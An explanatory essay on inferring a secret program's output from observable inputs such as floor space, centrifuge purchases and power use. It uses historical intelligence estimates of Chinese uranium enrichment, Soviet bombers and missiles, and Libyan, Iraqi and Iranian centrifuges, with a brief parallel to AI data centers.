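# Inferring a secret program's results from its inputs, and why capacity is not output

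## What the inference is and the links it depends on

Governments, arms inspectors and researchers sometimes need to know how much a secret program produces when they cannot see the product. They can often see inputs, such as a building, a delivery of machines, a power line or a budget, and from these they estimate the output. US intelligence agencies did this with the Chinese nuclear program in the 1960s. Analysts now do it with AI developers, whose data centers are visible in satellite images but whose pace of internal research is not.

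The inferred result can be far from the truth. In July 1963, American analysts judged that the uranium plant at Lanzhou in China needed at least twice its floor area to make weapon-grade material and would probably make none before 1966 (*Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 13–2–63*, 1963, later published by the State Department). China exploded a uranium device in October 1964, and the uranium came from Lanzhou, according to Burr (2014) in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*.

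That estimate was too low. The more familiar mistake is to overestimate, by assuming that a program produces as much as its visible inputs would allow. We can call this "capacity-equals-output reasoning."

### Why outsiders count inputs

A finished nuclear weapon is easy to hide. The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) notes that a house-size building could hold hundreds of them, and that their radiation is detectable only within about 100 meters, even without shielding. The plants that make the material are harder to hide. A reactor that produces enough plutonium for roughly ten first weapons a year gives off about 250 megawatts of heat, as much as a small city, which infrared sensors on satellites can detect.

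AI has a similar split. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contrasts computing hardware, which people can find, count and withhold, with trained models, algorithms and data, which are intangible and easy to copy. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a data center with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city, and its power infrastructure is easy to see from orbit.

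A secret program also gets its inputs from outside sellers, who keep records. According to the same proposal, even classified government programs have probably bought their chips through channels that an investigator could trace. The small number of sellers makes tracing easier. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, treats AI capability as the product of a stack of inputs, from minerals through chips to trained models, and finds that supply is more concentrated closer to the raw materials.

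All this holds for large inputs but less so for small ones. The National Research Council estimates that a centrifuge plant able to enrich uranium for about ten weapons a year would occupy about 10,000 square meters and draw about 300 kilowatts, which is ordinary for a large commercial building. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) similarly concludes that power use does not distinguish small data centers from large hospitals, hotels or cold-storage warehouses, and that the world has tens of thousands of candidate sites. An observer's count is therefore biased toward large facilities and may miss small ones entirely.

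### The chain from input to output

In a hypothetical example, a factory behind a wall makes several kinds of valves, and an outsider wants to know how many type A valves it makes in a year. The outsider learns from a shipping record that 40 machines went in. The manufacturer's catalogue lists each machine's rated capacity as 1,000 valves a year.

The machines are an *input*, meaning anything the program uses that an outsider may observe. Forty machines at 1,000 valves a year each give a *nominal capacity* of 40,000 valves a year, which is what the inputs would yield if everything worked at its rated performance all the time. The machines stand idle for a quarter of the year, so *utilisation*, the share of time or of nominal capacity in use, is 0.75. A fifth of the valves are faulty and are scrapped, so efficiency is 0.8. These losses reduce the *effective capacity* to 24,000 valves a year,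 and management gives only half of that to type A. This *allocation* differs from the other losses because nothing physical forces it, and management could change it next week.

Written out, the chain is:

**output = units of input × rated yield per unit × utilisation × efficiency × share allocated to the product**

| Link | Value in the factory | Running result, valves a year |
|---|---|---|
| Units of input | 40 machines | – |
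| Rated yield per unit | 1,000 a year | 40,000 (nominal capacity) |
| Utilisation | 0.75 | 30,000 |
| Efficiency | 0.8 | 24,000 (effective capacity) |
| Share allocated to type A | 0.5 | 12,000 |

The chain follows a single input, the machines, and a valve needs more than machine time. Suppose each finished type A valve takes 2 kilograms of a special alloy and one rubber seal, and the factory can get 16,000 kilograms of the alloy and 30,000 seals a year. The seals suffice for 30,000 valves and the machine time for 12,000, but the alloy only for 8,000. So the factory makes 8,000. The alloy is the *bottleneck*, the scarcest necessary input, and the general rule is:

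**output = the smallest value of (amount of each necessary input ÷ amount needed per unit of product)**

Economists call this a fixed-proportions, or Leontief, production function. When production works this way, an outsider can misjudge changes in output. If the factory buys another 40 machines, the outsider sees a new hall go up and doubles the estimate, but output stays at 8,000. Output would rise by as much as half, with no visible change, if the factory instead found a second supplier of alloy.

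The rule is exact only when no input can replace another. A factory that could machine the valve from ordinary steel by using more machine hours could produce more than the rule predicts. How far one input can replace another is an empirical question, and the answer differs a lot between a uranium plant and a research laboratory.

Treating capacity as output uses only the first two links. It assumes that utilisation, efficiency and the allocated share all equal 1, and it ignores the bottleneck rule. For the invented factory, this gives an estimate of 40,000 valves, when the true figure is 8,000.

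American factories ran at an average of 78.2 percent of capacity over 1972–2024, according to the Federal Reserve's *Capacity Utilization Explanatory Notes*, and manufacturing as a whole has passed 90 percent only in wartime. In October 2026 US industry, which here includes mines and utilities, stood at 76.4 percent, as EconoTimes reported in *U.S. Industrial Production Falls 0.4% Despite Factory Gains* (2026). An outside observer working from nominal capacity should expect lower percentages, because the Federal Reserve divides output by the most a plant can sustain on a realistic work schedule, after normal downtime and assuming it can get all the inputs it needs.

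Using 0.78 in the chain for a secret program would still be a mistake. Civilian factories often run below capacity because demand is low. A weapons program with priority access to a state's resources may run more like a wartime factory, while a plant with new and unreliable machinery may use far less of its capacity than either.

### Could make, is making, will make

People who argue about a secret program's output are often answering different questions: what the program could make, what it is making now, and what it will make. The valve factory could make 24,000 type A valves a year if management turned the whole plant over to them and found enough alloy and seals. It is making 8,000. Next year's output depends on what management wants and what suppliers agree to sell, so it can't be determined by counting machines.

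A *capability estimate* answers only the first question. Abbot Smith, an American intelligence officer, defined capabilities in *Notes on 'Capabilities' in National Intelligence*, a paper for colleagues, as courses of action within a foreign nation's power that would affect US security if carried out. Smith thought that working these out was a job one could teach and refine, in which "soothsaying is reduced to a minimum." Predicting what a nation will do was also necessary, but it depended much more on judgment and luck. Smith gave the example of Iceland. Britain could certainly conquer it, and American interests would suffer, but no estimate needs to mention the possibility because the conquest would serve no known British aim.

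The questions require different evidence. Counts of machines and floor space help answer the first. The second requires more direct evidence of production, such as signs that the plant is running or traces of its output. To answer the third, an observer has to know about plans and motives.

Even the first question is incomplete until someone states the conditions. The factory could make 24,000 valves a year only if it tripled its supply of alloy. With its current supply, it could make at most 8,000, however management divides up the machines. Two analysts may report its capability as 24,000 and 8,000 and both be right, because they assume different supplies of alloy.

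### How errors multiply

Each link in the chain is uncertain, and multiplying the links compounds the uncertainty. Suppose an outsider can only narrow each of the five factors to between half and double their best guess. Multiplying the factors adds their logarithms, so we can measure the errors in doublings, with each link uncertain by one doubling either way.

Independent errors partly cancel, because some will be high and some low. The spread of their sum grows with the square root of the number of terms, a rule that *Explicit tracking of uncertainty increases the power of quantitative rule-of-thumb reasoning* (2014) states for quick calculations in cell biology, where the terms have similar relative uncertainties. Five links, each uncertain by a factor of 2, give a combined uncertainty of √5 ≈ 2.24 doublings, or a factor of about 4.7. If all five errors run in the same direction, they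 add up to 5 doublings, or a factor of 32.

For a best guess of 10,000 valves, independent errors leave a range of about 2,100 to 47,000. Fully correlated errors widen it to about 310 to 320,000. Partly correlated errors still leave a wide range. If the errors on every pair of links have a correlation of 0.5, the combined uncertainty is √(5 + 20 × 0.5) ≈ 3.9 doublings, a factor of about 15.

Much therefore depends on whether the errors are independent, and there are two reasons to doubt that they are. The first is that some factors in the chain have upper limits. Utilisation and the allocated share cannot exceed 1, and neither can efficiency if the rating is a true maximum. An observer who sets all three to 1 can only overstate them, so the three errors cannot offset one another. If the true value of each is one half, the estimate is eight times too high.

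The second reason is that analysts bring preconceptions to their estimates. Ruggles and Brodie (1947), looking back on economic intelligence in the Second World War, wrote that the reports on any given plant were so contradictory that an analyst could find support for any rate of output. Analysts fell back on what seemed reasonable, and so on what they already believed. Someone who already thinks a program formidable will tend to choose the high end for the number of machines, how well they run, and how much of their time goes to the weapon, so a single preconception can raise all three estimates.

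Using a single best guess for each link hides how uncertain the product is. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows this with the chain of factors that astronomers multiply to estimate how many civilizations the galaxy holds. In its toy example, the best guess for every factor is 0.1 and the product is one in a billion, which implies that an empty galaxy would be extremely unlikely. When each factor has a range instead, products as low as one in 200 billion are not especially unlikely, and an empty galaxy becomes quite plausible. An estimate for a factory that multiplies five best guesses should likewise come with a range for the product, and that range should allow for correlated errors.

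### Errors on the low side, and capacity as a ceiling

The last three links can only bring output below nominal capacity. If a program makes more than an observer's estimate of its nominal capacity, the error must be in the first two links. The observer either missed some units or underestimated how much each one yields. For example, the valve factory might have a second workshop in a rented warehouse, or its engineers might have retooled the machines to make 3,000 valves a year each. The bottleneck rule can also produce an underestimate if the observer tracks alloy purchases but does not know about a stockpile from earlier years or a new design that needs half as much alloy.

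High and low errors can also cancel, so that wrong assumptions produce a correct estimate. Suppose the factory has 100 machines but the outsider knows of only 40, and idle time, scrap and other products together take away 60 percent of what the 100 could make. With enough alloy, true output is 40,000. The outsider assumes that 40 machines run at full capacity on type A and also gets 40,000. If the factory doubles its output next year by running the same machines harder, the outsider will have no way to detect the increase.

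Because the last three links can only reduce the result, a capacity figure can serve as a sound upper bound if the observer knows every input and the process, and if the yield per unit is a true maximum. A catalogue rating may not be, since factories can exceed their normal limits for a while. The Federal Reserve's *Capacity and Capacity Utilization Methodology* defines capacity as a sustainable maximum and excludes the higher level that a plant might reach briefly. The US survey described in the Census Bureau's *About the Quarterly Survey of Plant Capacity Utilization* collects separate figures for a plant's actual production, its full production capability and what it could produce in a national emergency. An upper bound for a secret program in a hurry should be based on the emergency figure.

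Such a check can be tight, as it was in South Africa. After the country announced in 1993 that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons, the International Atomic Energy Agency checked whether it had declared all its highly enriched uranium. According to the National Research Council, inspectors used the enrichment plant's historical records and design documents to recalculate its production day by day, and they also examined the facilities and interviewed the staff. The amount the plant could have made matched the declaration to within 25 kilograms, or roughly 5 percent. Although South Africa cooperated throughout, the inspectors found that the official accounts understated how much of the fissile isotope, uranium-235, remained in the plant's waste, and they had to measure waste samples to confirm their calculation.

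## Estimating production from the size of a building

The size of the roof is often the first thing outsiders learn about a secret factory, because they can measure it from an aerial photograph if they know the scale. To estimate output, analysts have to convert roof area to floor space, and then floor space to product. They can do the first conversion fairly well, but the second requires knowing what equipment is on the floor.

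### Measuring a bomber plant

In October 1957 the CIA completed a secret study of Airframe Plant No. 23 at Fili, about four miles west of the Kremlin. The plant made the Bison, a heavy bomber, and was one of the five largest airframe plants in the Soviet Union. The study, *Estimated Floorspace of Moscow/Fili Airframe Plant No. 23* (1957), was part of a series that measured Soviet aircraft factories one by one.

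The analysts first measured a roof area of about 2.1 million square feet from vertical photographs that German aircraft had taken in September 1942. Roof area doesn't include upper floors, so they added 280,000 square feet of multistory space, relying mainly on interrogations of returned German prisoners of war who had been at the plant. Observers on the ground had also photographed three large new buildings, which the analysts believed were complete by early 1956.

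| Step | Main evidence | Square feet |
|---|---|---|
| Roof area in 1942 | German aerial photographs | 2.1 million |
| Upper floors | Prisoners' reports | 280,000 |
| New buildings | Photographs from the ground | 420,000 |
| Total floor space | | 2.8 million |

Only about 190,000 square feet of this, or 7 percent, was the final assembly area. The analysts placed it in the central section of one building and estimated that section at 480 by 400 feet. Final assembly had been in a different building until the late 1940s, so an analyst with only the wartime photographs and the prisoners' reports would have measured the wrong building.

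The analysts acknowledged several gaps in their evidence. They had no information on the assembly hall's current layout and could not work out how aircraft moved through it. They did not know what the three new buildings were for, but guessed that two were for subassembly work and the third for making wings or fuselages. They linked two of the buildings to the Bison because their construction and the bomber's production seemed to have begun at nearly the same time. The prisoners' information was out of date because the plant had changed significantly after they left. The analysts presented 2.8 million square feet as a minimum.

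### From square feet to aircraft

The declassified study gives no production figure. An analyst would have needed several more numbers to estimate one, and an invented example shows how much the estimate would depend on them.

Suppose a heavy bomber, with room to work around it, needs a rectangle of 170 by 160 feet. Dividing the area of the hall by the area of the rectangle suggests that seven bombers fit at once. But a hall of 480 by 400 feet has room for only six such rectangles, in two rows of three, unless the wings overlap. The rest of the calculation is:

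**aircraft per year = positions in the hall × working days per year ÷ days each aircraft spends there**

If each bomber spends 30 days in the hall and the plant works 300 days a year, six positions yield 60 bombers a year. A second shift, with enough trained workers to staff it, might halve the time each bomber spends there and raise the yield to 120.

Experience shortens the work further. A common rule of thumb for airframes is that the labor needed for each one falls by 20 percent every time the total number built doubles. By this rule, the tenth aircraft takes 48 percent as many hours as the first, and the hundredth takes 23 percent. The same workforce could therefore build the hundredth bomber in about half the time of the tenth. A second shift and this much experience would together raise the hall's output from 60 bombers a year to about 240 without any increase in the size of the building.

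Output could also be far lower than 60. The hall might stand half empty because engines arrive late, or because the ministry has ordered few bombers. American intelligence overestimated Soviet bomber production in the mid-1950s, but the Fili study does not show that estimating from floor space caused the error.

### Thousands of missiles from factory floors

That same year, floor space reportedly did play a part in an estimate of Soviet missiles. Herbert York, a nuclear physicist, and Jerome Wiesner, an electrical engineer, were working for the Gaither panel, a committee that advised President Eisenhower on defense against nuclear attack. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, York said their task was to take a fresh look at what the Soviets were doing and could be doing in the near future.

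According to the military website We Are The Mighty, the two men worked out how much factory floor space the Soviet Union had, then tried to estimate how many rockets it could build in a year. They did not know how much of the space was for rockets, how efficient the factories were, or whether the factories had enough materials. For a worst case, they assumed that the factories were as efficient as American ones, used most of the available space for rockets, and had enough labor and materials. Under those assumptions, they estimated that the Soviet Union could build thousands of missiles within a few years, or at least one a day.

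*The Pentagon's Brain* (Jacobsen, 2015) calls the number a wild guess. It reports that the Soviets had built four intercontinental missiles by the summer of 1957 and would build roughly a hundred more in the next few years. One missile a day for three years is about 1,100, roughly eleven times as many. Three assumptions that each inflate the result 2.2-fold are enough to produce an error of that size.

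Thirty years later York conceded that the estimate was "quite wrong" and explained that he had known only a little about the Soviet missile program. The floor-space calculation comes from a popular account rather than a panel record, so its details are uncertain. If that account is right, York and Wiesner estimated capability under very generous conditions.

### An enrichment plant that looked too small

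At Lanzhou, American analysts made the opposite mistake and concluded that a building could not do what it was about to do.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, and a weapon needs around 90 percent. The Lanzhou plant used gaseous diffusion, in which compressors push a uranium gas through porous barriers. Molecules that carry the lighter uranium-235 pass through slightly more easily, so the gas on the far side is slightly enriched. Each step is called a stage, and a plant links thousands of stages in a series called a cascade. The number of stages limits how far the plant can enrich uranium, and the flow of gas through them determines how much it produces. An analyst who knows how much floor space each stage takes can therefore use the size of the hall to estimate the highest enrichment the plant can reach.

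U-2 spy planes had photographed the plant in 1959 and again in March and June 1963. American analysts judged the hall to be roughly 1,900 by 150 feet, enough for about 1,800 stages, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Lanzhou Nuclear Fuel Complex*. They believed that weapon-grade uranium required about 4,000. The US intelligence community's July 1963 estimate, *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program*, concluded that the hall could make only low-enriched uranium for reactors. It judged an adjacent area inside the security fence to be the site for an extension, where work might be starting. The estimate put weapon-grade production no earlier than 1966 and called 1968–69 more likely, given the technical difficulties and the construction still to be done.

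The analysts also considered the plant's power supply. The June photographs showed just two of a probable 38 transformers in place, and a nearby hydroelectric station was far from finished. This evidence helped them estimate when the plant could start, whereas floor area helped them estimate what it could make once running. A year earlier, the US intelligence community's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 13–2–62* (1962) had said that the plant, if it was a diffusion plant at all, probably could not make weapon-grade uranium before 1965. Although the analysts now had better photographs, their new date was less accurate.

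Zhang (2017), in *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile*, reconstructs from Chinese sources what was happening inside:

| Date | Event at Lanzhou |
|---|---|
| December 1959 | Workers finish the main building and install the first diffusers |
| November 1962 | Installation of all the cascades is complete |
| April 1963 | The first group of cascades starts up |
| 14 January 1964 | The plant begins to make 90 percent enriched uranium |
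| July 1964 | All the cascades are running |
| 16 October 1964 | China tests a uranium device |

When the American estimate appeared, the hall had been full of equipment for eight months, and some of that equipment had been running for three. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the analysts thought the Chinese might be making test runs with a few stages.

The plant also depended on uranium gas, an input far too small for the spy planes to pick out. Soviet advisers had left without handing over the technology for making it. A Beijing institute made the first supply with two simple stoves, each two meters high, and had produced 18.5 tons by October 1963, according to Zhang. That much gas contains about 12.5 tons of uranium. A plant that leaves 0.4 percent uranium-235 in its waste could turn this into about 43 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. Until a full-scale gas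 plant made its first delivery in February 1964, the gas supply limited how much Lanzhou could make, whatever the size of its hall.

### How the belief survived the test

Analysts had expected China's first device to use plutonium. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told the Cabinet that the device had "to our surprise" contained uranium-235, according to a diary entry described in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001). Even so, the belief about floor area persisted after the explosion.

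Hughes (1964), who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, wrote *The Chinese Test* for the Secretary of State two weeks after the test. Hughes reported that most experts, though not all, had thought a single building at Lanzhou could not make weapon-grade uranium. The plant had looked complete and ready to run when a plane photographed it again in September 1963, but analysts had again judged that it was not operating. Their new explanations for the test assumed that Lanzhou had started only about a year before it. Hughes called these explanations "only just feasible" because there seemed to be too little time or too little space.

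The other explanations also had problems. A second diffusion plant elsewhere would have needed about 100 megawatts, which was hard to square with what was known of the Chinese power grid. The Soviet Union might have supplied the uranium, but China was publicly complaining that Moscow had refused it a sample bomb. A plant that separated the isotopes with magnets could have escaped notice, but the method was expensive and the United States had abandoned it. Estimates of China's future arsenal ranged from very low to very high, depending on which explanation an analyst chose.

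Zhang notes that a U-2 with infrared sensors confirmed in December 1964 that the Lanzhou plant was running. The Director of Central Intelligence's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (February 1965) still held that Lanzhou had most likely enriched the uranium only partway and that a magnetic process had completed the enrichment. No one had found a facility for that process. The analysts had inferred one, apparently to reconcile the uranium in the bomb with their belief about the hall.

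### Why the hall seemed too small

A bad measurement is one explanation for why analysts thought the Lanzhou hall was too small, but correcting it would not have changed their conclusion. Arms Control Wonk's *Historical Note on the Jinkouhe Gaseous Diffusion Plant* says that an early error in the hall's size made estimates of Chinese enrichment uncertain for decades. The 1963 dimensions give an area of about 2.65 hectares, and later measurement gives about 3.9. If both figures cover the same part of the building, the hall was nearly half again as large as analysts believed. At the floor area per stage they were using, the larger hall would still have held only about 2,650 stages, far short of 4,000.

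The Defense Intelligence Agency's *An Assessment of the Chicom Ability to Produce and Deliver Nuclear Weapons* (1964), written five weeks after the test, agreed that the hall probably held too few stages for ordinary operation. It suggested a different explanation, that the Chinese could have enriched the uranium in batches by collecting partly enriched gas and sending it through the same stages again.

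A rough calculation shows why this could work. Enriching natural uranium to 90 percent raises the ratio of uranium-235 to the heavier uranium-238 about 1,250-fold. The effects of successive stages multiply, so a cascade with half the necessary stages raises the ratio by the square root of 1,250, or about 35. One pass takes natural uranium to about 20 percent, and a second pass takes that to 90 percent. Output is lower because the same machines must do both passes and the operators have to change over between them.

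Batch running may have helped at the beginning, since the plant reached 90 percent enrichment in January 1964, six months before the last of its cascades started up. It is a less convincing explanation for the plant's later production. Zhang reports in *Reassessing China's Military Inventory of Highly Enriched Uranium* that China never expanded the building. The Federation of American Scientists reports a second hall, but Zhang's account is more detailed and draws on later evidence. The original hall kept making weapon-grade uranium until about 1980, at a rate that rose severalfold. The simplest explanation is that its cascade was always long enough to make weapon-grade uranium without batch running.

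That suggests American analysts assumed the wrong design. They expected a Chinese plant to have a pair of large halls, so they read a single hall as half a plant. But according to Zhang's 2017 history, Moscow agreed in 1956 to supply diffusion equipment it had just retired, not a copy of its newest plant, and China cut the planned size significantly the next year to save money. If the retired machines were smaller than the analysts assumed, that would explain the stage count. Fitting 4,000 stages into 3.9 hectares leaves just under 10 square meters for each, compared with nearly 15 in the American calculation. The size of the machines is a guess, but a wrong design assumption together with the bad measurement explains more of the record than either batch running or a hidden second facility.

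The analysts' error was easier to keep because they expected a plutonium bomb. In the spring of 1963 they had found what they believed was a plutonium reactor at Baotou, and Burr writes that this discovery encouraged that expectation. But the official Chinese history, translated in the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Selections From 'China Today'* (1988), says that when the Soviets left in 1960, the Lanzhou plant was basically complete, while the plutonium reactor had little more than a concrete base. The ministry in charge suspended the reactor and put its effort into uranium.

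### Capacity per hectare

Analysts can also use a diffusion plant's floor area to estimate how much it produces, by applying the ratio of capacity to area from plants they know better. Capacity is measured in separative work units (SWU), which quantify enrichment work. One tonne SWU is 1,000 SWU.

The Soviet D-5 building at Novouralsk covered 13 hectares and had a capacity of 650 tonnes SWU a year, or 50 per hectare. The French plant at Pierrelatte covered 12 hectares and had a capacity of 500 tonnes, or about 42 per hectare. At these densities, the 3.9 hectares at Lanzhou would have a capacity of between 160 and 195 tonnes a year.

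| Estimate for Lanzhou | Tonnes SWU a year |
|---|---|
| Area method, 3.9 hectares | 160–195 |
| Area method, 2.65 hectares as measured in 1963 | 110–130 |
| Zhang's reconstruction, 1964–65 | 25 |
| Zhang's reconstruction, 1975 | 100 |
| Zhang's reconstruction, 1979 | 170 |
| Zhang's reconstruction, 2000 | 250 |

The area method is about right for the years around 1980. Its estimates are six to eight times too high for the plant's first two years and a fifth to a third too low for its last year. For 1975, the mismeasured hall area gives a better estimate than the true area, but only because the error in the area offsets an error in the density.

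Zhang's numbers are estimates, and they are firmer for the later years. The final capacity comes from a Chinese statement that a new centrifuge plant at the site, rated at 500 tonnes, had twice the capacity of the old one. The figure for 1964–65 is in line with a 1971 estimate that Ralph Lapp, a Manhattan Project physicist, based on American experience at Oak Ridge. *China's HEU and Plutonium Production and Stocks* (Zhang 2011) had earlier put the starting capacity at 20 tonnes and the 1975 capacity at 90. These revisions are too small to make the area method accurate for the early years.

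Capacity per hectare under the same roof rose about tenfold, from 6 tonnes to 64, through changes that would have done little to alter the roof. The operators learned to run the plant, then fitted better barriers and pushed more gas through them. Between 1975 and 1978 alone, they raised the flow by 35 to 47 percent. Later they rearranged the cascades and installed better diffusers.

Electricity use can serve as a second check because diffusion plants consume so much of it. In July 1963 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency estimated from the transformers and a nearby power station that Lanzhou could draw about 100 megawatts. The size of the cooling towers and the hall seemed to fit that figure. Zhang notes that a modern diffusion plant needs about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU, so 100 megawatts used year-round would give about 350 tonnes, well above anything in the reconstruction. A plant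 producing 25 tonnes a year with 100 megawatts would have needed 14 times as much electricity per SWU as a modern one, so Lanzhou either drew much less power or was very inefficient. The analysts could infer the plant's intended size from the agreement among the transformers, cooling towers and floor area, but not how well it would run.

The agency then estimated that Lanzhou, with its hall doubled, could probably make 1,200 to 1,500 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year. Lapp's later estimate for the undoubled plant at start-up was about 136 kilograms. American analysts had thus expected China to take longer than it did to make enough uranium for a bomb, but their estimate of the plant's output was several times too high, even allowing for the doubling.

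Much the same happened with China's second diffusion plant, at Jinkouhe, also called Heping. In 1972 the Defense Intelligence Agency expected it to be fully operational by late 1974 and to make 750 to 2,950 kilograms a year, equivalent to about 150 to 590 tonnes SWU if the waste held 0.3 percent uranium-235. In Zhang's 2017 reconstruction, the plant started in 1970 at about 50 tonnes SWU a year and reached 110 in 1975. The agency's date was late because the plant lies in a gorge that is usually under cloud, and the last good satellite image the analysts had was from August 1968, Arms Control Wonk found. Zhang suspects that their capacity estimate was high because they may again have assumed an extension that China never built.

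Using a range of densities is safer than borrowing a single figure. The Lanzhou record supports densities from 6 to 64 tonnes per hectare, depending on the plant's age and equipment, which gives 25 to 250 tonnes for a hall of 3.9 hectares. That range is too wide to date a first bomb or size an arsenal, but it can still show that a claim is implausible. A 1989 report put Lanzhou at about 300 tonnes a year, or 77 per hectare. That is about 1.5 times the density at Novouralsk, and Zhang's later reconstruction puts Lanzhou's capacity at the time well below 250 tonnes.

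## Estimating enriched uranium from centrifuges bought and installed

Gas centrifuges have replaced diffusion as the preferred way to enrich uranium. A centrifuge plant is small and draws little power, so outsiders learn much less from its roof than they did from the roof of the diffusion plant at Lanzhou. Instead, they estimate output by multiplying the number of machines, taken from a purchase order or an inspector's visit, by the rating of each machine. This can overestimate output, because many machines on an order never enrich any uranium and the rating can be several times too high.

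### Centrifuges, cascades and separative work

A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas in a fast-turning tube called the rotor. The heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, press toward the wall, leaving the gas near the middle slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine enriches only a little and handles very little gas, so engineers pipe many together into a cascade, as in a diffusion plant. At Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, a standard cascade had 164 machines and turned natural uranium into reactor-grade uranium with about 3.5 percent uranium-235. The depleted uranium left over is the waste, or tails.

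To explain separative work units, the measure used above for Lanzhou, the Federation of American Scientists' *Calculating Output of the New Iranian Uranium Enrichment Plant* compares a plant to a pump, which can lift a lot of water a short way or a little water a long way. With the same capacity, a plant can enrich a lot of uranium slightly, for reactors, or a little uranium highly, for bombs. The formula is:

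**SWU = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))**

P, T and F are the kilograms of uranium in the product, tails and feed, and p, t and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture shifts toward either one, so the formula measures how much more separated the isotopes are at the end than at the start.

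A common benchmark for one simple bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the amount in 27.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. The work this takes depends on how much uranium-235 the operators leave in the tails. If they leave 0.2 percent, they need about 4.9 tonnes of natural uranium and 6,300 SWU. If they leave 0.46 percent, they need 9.9 tonnes but only 4,450 SWU. A program with plenty of uranium but too few centrifuges can therefore finish sooner by leaving more uranium-235 in the tails.

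### Libya's ten thousand centrifuges

After Libya renounced its secret nuclear weapons program in December 2003, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reconstructed what the country had bought. The supplier was the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who sold centrifuge technology on the black market. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab* (2008), Libya received two advanced L-2 centrifuges in September 2000. It then ordered 5,000 more and later raised the order to 10,000.

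Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* (2025) uses the performance of Pakistan's P-2 to rate similar Iranian models at 4 to 5 SWU a year. If the L-2 performed like the P-2, 10,000 of them would have had a nominal capacity of 40,000 to 50,000 SWU, enough for six to eight simple bombs a year.

Parts for the L-2 began to arrive in large quantities in December 2002, but the IAEA found that they included no rotating parts. Libya had casings and piping but could not build a working L-2 without rotors. It had done little better with an older model, the L-1. In 1997 it received 20 assembled machines and components for 200 more, but it did not successfully test one until October 2000. Technicians then began installing cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines. None was complete by April 2002, when Libya decided to move the equipment for security reasons.

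Libya was also short of uranium hexafluoride gas. It had imported about 2 tonnes, containing roughly 1.35 tonnes of uranium. Even with tails of 0.2 percent, that would yield less than 8 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, under a third of the benchmark for one bomb. The country had 2,263 tonnes of uranium concentrate from Niger but no way to turn it into the gas. A conversion plant it bought in 1986 was designed to make other uranium compounds and never ran. An analyst who saw only the centrifuge order would have missed this shortage, which would have remained even if every rotor had arrived.

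The order did reveal Libya's aim, since Libya confirmed that the program was meant to produce nuclear weapons. The missing components also mattered for estimates of other countries' programs. A State Department official quoted in *IAEA*, an Arms Control Association article, offered three possibilities: the suppliers had cheated Libya, someone had sent the parts back, or a third party had them. In the last case, an analyst would have had to move the parts from the Libyan estimate to another country's.

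### Iraq's aluminum tubes

Libya at least ordered centrifuges because it wanted centrifuges. Analysts of Iraq misjudged what a purchase was for.

In the years before the 2003 war, Iraq tried to buy more than 100,000 high-strength aluminum tubes, according to Albright (2003), a physicist who follows nuclear programs. Centrifuge rotors can be made of such aluminum. An American intelligence item, *Iraq Procuring Possible Nuclear-Related Gas Centrifuge Equipment* (2001), estimated that Iraq could use the tubes to build a cascade in five to seven years. Before the war, President Bush and senior officials called the tubes key centrifuge components and a sign that Iraq would soon be able to make highly enriched uranium.

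Experts at the US Energy Department and its laboratories thought other military uses for the tubes were more plausible. In a document published by the National Security Archive, they pointed out that the tubes closely resembled ones Iraq had used as casings for an 81-millimeter rocket. Iraq had declared a stock of more than 65,000 tubes of the same alloy in 1996. The IAEA also concluded before the war that the specifications fitted rockets. Iraq could have modified the tubes for centrifuges, but Prather's *Smoking Rockets* quotes the agency as saying they were "not directly suitable for such use."

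Charles Duelfer, who led the American search for Iraqi weapons after the war, testified in 2004 that the tubes were solely for conventional rockets, the Arms Control Association reported. A presidential commission also found that most US intelligence agencies had "erroneously concluded" that the tubes were for centrifuges. It blamed poor technical analysis and too little knowledge of the relevant weapons technology (excerpted in OnTheIssues, *Report of the Commission on Intelligence on WMDs*, 2005).

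The size of the order was a reason to doubt that the tubes were meant for centrifuges. At one rotor per tube, 100,000 tubes would make more than ten times as many centrifuges as Iran had installed at Natanz by late 2009. Iraq might have expected to spoil many tubes while making rotors, but armies use rockets by the thousand, and the existing stock of 65,000 showed that Iraq already bought such tubes on this scale. Even if analysts thought Iraq could turn the tubes into rotors, they still needed evidence that it intended to.

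### Installed machines and working machines

In Iran, inspectors could enter the plants and count centrifuges, which removed any doubt about whether the machines had arrived or what they were for. Their reports still list the machines Iran had installed separately from those it was feeding with gas. The counts below for Natanz come from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2009) and IAEA (2010). Those for Fordow, a smaller plant inside a mountain near the city of Qom, come from the Arms Control Association's *Iran Moves Forward on Nuclear Facilities*. The figures for early 2015 come from the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), and those for May 2025 come from Iran Watch.

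| Date | Plants | Installed | Enriching | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2009 | Natanz | 8,692 | 3,936 | 45% |
| November 2010 | Natanz | 8,426 | 4,816 at most | 57% |
| November 2012 | Fordow | 2,784 | 696 | 25% |
| Early 2015 | Natanz and Fordow, first model only | 18,458 | about 10,180 | 55% |
| May 2025 | All declared plants | 21,951 | 18,015 | 82% |

Some of the idle machines were close to running. At the November 2009 count, 12 complete cascades, with nearly 2,000 centrifuges, were under vacuum but held no gas. Operators often test centrifuges by spinning them this way, so a spinning centrifuge may not be enriching uranium.

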